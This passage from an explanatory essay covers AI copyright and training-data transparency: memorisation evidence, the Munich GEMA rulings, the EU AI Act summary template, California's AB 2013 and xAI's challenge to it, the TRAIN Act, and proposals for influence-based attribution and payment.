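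Haviv and colleagues also argue that memorisation is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. A model can memorise facts, ideas or standard phrases, which copyright doesn't protect. Copyright in a novel also extends to its characters and plot, so an output could infringe without sharing a long phrase with the book. Haviv and colleagues would rather have researchers and courts assess outputs instead. Lemley and Cooper would also prefer a rule about outputs, but doubt that current US law allows it.

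### Matches, extraction rates and influence scores as evidence

A US claimant generally has to prove that the output is similar to the original work and that the developer had access to that work. A verbatim match between the two is evidence of similarity, and finding the work in the training corpus shows access. GEMA didn't need a corpus search because neither OpenAI nor Suno disputed having trained on the songs. When the corpus is secret, a long and distinctive match in the output can be strong evidence that the model trained on the work.

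Copyright law also makes duplicates less of a problem. If forty websites carry the county history and a model outputs a chapter of it, the publisher doesn't have to prove which website the chapter came from, because all forty carry copies of the same work. The website may still matter for a defence. OpenAI argued that copies of the lyrics were available online without any notice reserving the right to mine them, and GEMA answered that most of those pages did carry such notices.

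If the model had only stated that the first lighthouse keeper was a schoolteacher, the publisher would have no claim, even if the county history were the only source, because copyright does not protect facts.

An extraction rate is useful in court only if it is measured on the work in dispute rather than the whole corpus. It can then be good evidence of memorisation, and under Lemley and Cooper's test it would also help decide whether there is a copy. A failed extraction proves much less, because another prompt or method might succeed.

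The Munich judges mentioned another kind of evidence for cases in which the training data is unknown. An expert can measure the probability the model assigns to each token, which tends to be very high for memorised text. This evidence would still need a comparison with text the model was not trained on, to rule out passages that are merely predictable.

An influence score is weaker evidence of copying than a match or an extraction. It estimates how much a work contributed to an output, but US courts have rejected the idea that contribution alone is enough to infringe. Lemley and Cooper cite decisions dismissing claims that a model, or everything it outputs, is an infringing adaptation of every work it trained on. A high score for a novel therefore wouldn't establish infringement if the output didn't resemble the novel.

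A low score doesn't clear the developer either, because duplicated or very well-learned text can get low scores. A developer could present a score near zero for a book that its chatbot reproduces in full.

Causal evidence would be more useful for a short or partly reworded passage, which could plausibly match the book by coincidence. To get it, though, a litigant might need to have a commercial chatbot retrained without the book, which few could afford.

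Influence scores are also a poor basis for dividing damages or licence fees, because they measure effects on the model's predictions, and a court calculating damages would want to know about money. Nine song lyrics could strongly influence answers about those songs but have almost no effect on OpenAI's revenue.

### The risk in testing one's own model

If the Munich reasoning survives on appeal, a developer that tests its own model and finds memorised works will have produced evidence of infringement. The judges also refused to give OpenAI a transition period, because it had known of the infringements for at least a year, since GEMA's warning letter, and could have trained a new model in that time. A court might treat a developer's own test results the same way as that letter.

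Filtering the outputs wouldn't remove this risk. A filter can stop a chatbot from reciting lyrics, which helps against claims about outputs and might make a copy in the parameters trivial under US law. Under the Munich ruling, the model would still contain a copy of the lyrics. The filter would also make memorisation harder for outsiders to detect.

Developers that release their models' parameters are the most exposed to copyright claims. Outsiders can calculate the probability that such a model will generate any given passage, which is how Cooper and his colleagues tested so many books. Each download may also count as a new copy, whereas a company that keeps its parameters private makes far fewer copies. Lemley and Cooper think a strict reading of the law treats open models more harshly, though they see no good policy reason for this.

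Under a rule based on outputs, finding memorised text in a model's parameters wouldn't by itself establish infringement, so developers could test their models and fix what they found with less fear of creating evidence against themselves. However, authors would lose their claim over the model and would have to wait until it reproduced their work for someone.

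## What the law requires developers to disclose

Most authors, unlike GEMA in its cases against OpenAI and Suno, face a developer that hasn't confirmed whether it trained on their work. An author who wants to sue over training must first prove that the developer used her work, as Matulionyte notes in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*. An author who would rather sell a licence also needs to know whether her work was used, but most developers keep their training data secret. The European Union and California now require developers to publish descriptions of that data.

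### The EU's training data summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind chatbots. Their developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, following an official template. The template came out in July 2025 with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which calls it a "common minimal baseline". Developers have to provide:

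- the types of data, such as text, images or audio, and the size of the datasets
- a list of the large public datasets they used
- information about private datasets, with less detail for licensed ones
- for scraped web pages, the names of the crawlers, the collection period, a description of the content and a list of the main domains
- any use of their own customers' data or of synthetic data, which is data generated by AI

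PYMNTS reports that the list of domains covers the top 10% by amount of data, or the top 5% for small and medium-sized companies. A developer that scraped 10 million domains would have to name a million of them, and the website of a small local history society would probably be among the other 9 million. If the website were listed, the society's members would learn that the developer had scraped it, but not whether the developer had kept a particular page after filtering or whether that page had affected the lighthouse answer.

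The AI Act also protects trade secrets. Recital 107 of its preamble says that the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, Compliance, and Confidentiality*, this lets developers withhold details of their algorithms and data processing. Critics worry that without independent review, developers could use secrecy as a "blanket excuse" for disclosing very little.

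### Enforcement in Europe

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from developers and fine those that give incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue. It adds that the Commission won't audit the content itself but can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of independent experts.

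Few developers published summaries of their training content until enforcement was close. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. The count had reached 39 by 7 August, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by AIAL, a research group in Dublin. AIAL has since found 80. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* describes many problems with vague, incomplete or hard-to-find information.

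AIAL also reports, citing the news outlet Euractiv, that the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied with the summary requirement. Training data doesn't seem to have been the office's first priority. Mondaq's *AI Round-Up August 2026* (2026) reports that at the end of August it sent formal requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about security practices. The AI Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", as the law firm WSGR notes, so the first cases may well end in corrected summaries rather than fines.

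### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces its twelve topics. Developers must name the sources or owners of the datasets and explain how the data serves the system's purpose. They must give the number of data points, which can be a range, and the types. They must also disclose:

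- whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether they bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how and why they cleaned or modified it
- when they collected it and first used it
- whether they used synthetic data

Lawmakers made the law vaguer before passing it. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), they responded to industry objections by replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowing general ranges for the number of data points.

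The published summaries are similarly general. OpenAI's refers to publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google's is one brief statement covering all of its generative AI services. It says that datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material, which tells a novelist only that her book could be in the data. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's summary the most detailed of the three, but concluded that none was specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright.

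### xAI's challenge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block AB 2013. It argued that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague to follow. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued.

The judge held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. Before relying on a model's answers, for instance, someone might want to know whether its developer had trained it on certain medical data. US states can regulate commercial speech more easily than political speech, but California still has to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and demands no more than necessary. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but not a likelihood, according to The Volokh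 Conspiracy's extracts. He left open whether further evidence would show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

The vaguer the summaries are, the more easily California can argue that they reveal no trade secrets, but the harder it is to argue that they help anyone. A duty to disclose influential training data would be easier to defend as useful, but more open to the objection that it reveals trade secrets.

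xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in effect. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for California wouldn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

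### Rights of access and explanation

Neither the EU summary nor AB 2013 requires a developer to identify the data that influenced an output. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask an organisation whether it is processing her personal data, and obtain a copy and any available information about where the data came from. In principle this covers training data, so a patient could ask a hospital whether it had used her notes to train a model.

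The right is harder to use against the developer of a chatbot. Article 11 excuses an organisation that can show it can't identify the person in its data, unless she supplies details that make identification possible. A developer with trillions of tokens of web text could argue that it can't tell which of many people with the same name a page describes. The right covers only personal data, so a novelist can't rely on it to find out whether a developer used her plot or prose.

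Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on some high-risk systems, including hiring systems. The organisation that used the system must provide these explanations, and it often has no access to the training data. A bank could explain that it rejected an application because of the applicant's income and debts. Neither article mentions training examples, and only a very broad reading would require the bank to say which earlier customers' records had influenced the model.

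### The TRAIN Act

The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let a copyright owner obtain a subpoena, a legally binding demand, requiring a developer to confirm or deny that it had trained on a particular work without permission. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court in a later case would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise.

Members of both parties introduced the bill in January 2026. It was still in committee when the law firm AGG published its analysis, *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle*. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce it again.

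AGG doubts that the bill would help authors much, because showing that a work was used for training doesn't prove infringement. In one case, a US judge called training "exceedingly" transformative, which favours fair use, so an author in a similar case could learn that her work was used and still lose. In another, a judge rejected fair use for a company that had used a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool.

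The answer also wouldn't show that the work had influenced any output. The publisher of the county history could learn that the book was in the corpus, but not whether the model's answer about the lighthouse depended on it. This may not matter for a copyright claim if the output is similar enough to the book.

### Five levels of access

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what the developer hands over. Applied to the county history, their levels look like this:

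| Level | What the developer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the content and how the developer processed it | The corpus includes books on local history |
| 1b. Supply chain information | A description of how the data was obtained, from whom and on what terms | The developer bought the books from a data vendor |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no for a particular document | This county history is in the corpus |
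| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data | A random sample of the books |
| 2c. Full access | All of the data | The whole corpus |

AB 2013 requires disclosure only at the two descriptive levels. The EU summary sometimes also lets readers look for a specific page, because anyone can download and search a public dataset that a developer names. A match does not prove that the page remained in the final training set, since developers filter public datasets before using them.

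Membership access is more complicated than a yes or no answer suggests, because a search for identical wording misses paraphrases, translations and even texts with typing errors. Shen and colleagues also cite research in which language models reproduced passages by piecing them together from fragments, although the training data contained none of the passages' original word sequences. A developer could therefore alter a text just enough for the search to fail and then truthfully report no match.

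### Three gaps

The first weakness Shen and colleagues identify in current laws is a "specification gap" between the required disclosures and the purposes lawmakers give for them. AB 2013, for example, requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information. For a model trained on much of the web, the answer is almost certainly yes, but an individual can't learn from it whether her own details are included. For that, she needs membership access, which Shen and colleagues say no current policy requires. The GDPR's right of access comes close to providing it for personal data, but not for copyrighted works in general.

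The table below lists the disclosure needed for each of four aims. The rows on privacy and infringement follow Shen and colleagues, and the rows on payment and safety apply the same reasoning.

| Aim | Disclosure needed | What attribution could add |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Whether the developer used a person's record | Whether the model depends on the record or can reproduce it |
| Infringement claims | Whether the developer used a work, and on what terms | Matches between an output and the work, or evidence that the model has memorised it |
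| Payment | Which works the developer used and who owns them | An estimate of how much each work contributed |
| Safety audits | A large sample of the data, or all of it | A shortlist of examples that may have caused a fault |

Privacy and infringement claims benefit mostly from the disclosure itself. Safety audits benefit more from attribution, because nobody can read billions of documents to find the few hundred that caused a model to behave badly. Auditors can also tolerate false leads, which would be much more serious in a payment scheme.

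The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Lawmakers often compare training data summaries to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues argue that US nutrition labels are a poor model. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this kind of sampling, and obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

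AB 2013 may be even harder to enforce, since it assigns no agency to check the summaries. The state's attorney general can probably act under California's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private claimants can't seek those penalties, and must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, not merely because the developer used their work. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer could rationally accept these risks rather than publish details that expose it to a much larger copyright claim.

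The impact gap is the possibility that even accurate disclosures change nothing. Most consumers won't read a long account of data processing, and those who do may find no alternative if every good model has similar sources. Developers can also meet disclosure requirements without changing their behaviour. When US law required food companies to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies faced less risk from reporting too much than too little. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material also reduces its risk, because the statement is hard to prove wrong.

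Shen and colleagues recommend a standard format and a single place to publish the summaries, so that journalists, researchers and charities can interpret them for everyone else. AIAL did this by comparing 80 summaries, which would have been much harder without the EU's common template.

### Should developers have to disclose influences?

Brando (2025), in *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a briefing for the European Parliament, argues that describing datasets is not enough. Rights holders who can't trace an output to their works can't easily show that it derives from them, and any payment has to be based on overall estimates. Brando argues that the records needed for tracing are missing because of how developers build their systems, not because AI makes this unavoidable. Brando therefore recommends that developers invest in tools that estimate influence,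 much as companies that process personal data have to assess the risks and put safeguards in place.

The law could also require developers to save evidence that only they can collect, such as checkpoints and gradients from the training run. Unless a developer saves these during training, nobody may be able to calculate the attribution when an author complains two years later.

The main objection concerns accuracy. Brando concedes that influence functions were still at the proof-of-concept stage in July 2025. Researchers can now run them on very large models, but only with small amounts of text, and different methods still give conflicting results. If a law required developers to report the most influential sources without naming a method, each developer could choose the one that suited it. But developers might have to keep using a method named in the law long after researchers had found a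 better one.

Cost is a serious objection to requiring influence scores, because a developer that hadn't saved gradients during training might have to pay for something like a second training run. Searching the corpus for matching text takes far less computation, and the results are easy to check. A duty to run such a search would therefore be much easier to justify today, although it would miss training data that influenced an output without sharing its wording.

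Developers also have a reasonable concern about trade secrets. As Popular AI reports, California told the Ninth Circuit that xAI hadn't named any specific trade secret that AB 2013 would make it publish. xAI answered that competitors could use an incomplete list of its sources to work out which data to gather. Competitors would learn more from a ranking by influence, because it would indicate which sources had been worth collecting. California's argument would therefore be weaker if the law required influence scores. Publishing influential examples can also expose personal records, particularly unusual ones.

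Finally, developers might have to produce evidence against themselves. Under the Munich rulings, a test for memorised lyrics would do this. US companies can't invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination to refuse, because it protects only individuals. A developer's wish to hide an infringement isn't a good reason to exempt it from disclosure either. But a developer that must report whatever it finds has a reason to run fewer tests, or to prefer methods that find little.

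### Paying creators by influence

Brando suggests two ways to pay creators whose work a model has learned from without copying it. One divides a shared pool according to which works are in the dataset. The other divides the money by each work's estimated influence.

Suppose a developer pays €1 million a year for 100,000 books. If each book counts equally, owners get €10 per book, and the developer needs only an accurate list of the books. This is easy to audit, but a book that the model relies on constantly earns the same as one that made no difference. Equal payment would also reward anyone who could get extra titles into the dataset.

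Dividing the money by influence would deal with the first problem but make payments far less predictable, because influence rankings can change a lot between training runs. A novelist could earn a large share from one version of a chatbot and almost nothing from the next, even if her book and the developer's use of it stayed the same. Averaging over several models would steady the payments but cost several times as much.

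Influence-based payment is still largely a proposal. Brando mentions a pilot project in which GEMA was working on attribution, but GEMA had not published its method. ProRata's deal with Danish publishers relies on retrieval, so it doesn't pay for what a model learned in training.

### Confidential access

The concerns about trade secrets and personal data are mainly objections to publication, because a court or an auditor can examine training data without making it public. Shen and colleagues cite *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which a US court allowed data owners to inspect OpenAI's training data for unauthorised use of their work. The AI Office can likewise demand technical documents that a developer would not publish.

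Under such an arrangement, an expert could search the whole corpus, test the model for memorised passages and run several attribution methods to see whether their results match. The author might receive only the results about her own book. The developer would also find it harder to choose a favourable method, provided the expert decided which ones to run.

Confidential access through litigation mostly helps large rights holders, because suing is slow and expensive, whereas anyone can read a public summary. Outsiders can't repeat the expert's work, and other authors may learn nothing from a confidential settlement. Regulators could act for people who can't afford to sue, but Shen and colleagues point out that government agencies have few AI experts. An inspector without the right training might search for exact phrases, find none and wrongly conclude that the developer hadn't used the work.

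An inspector also has to trust that the developer has handed over the complete corpus. Shen and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods as a possible solution. Before training, a developer would publish a short code calculated from the dataset, which would no longer match if anyone later changed or removed a document. The developer would then have to prove that every training step had used only data covered by that code. Such proofs are not yet practical for large models. Authors could also hide distinctive phrases or statistical patterns in their work and test whether a model had learned them, which requires no cooperation from the developer. Those marks would have to survive the developer's filtering, and they can't help with books already in the corpus.
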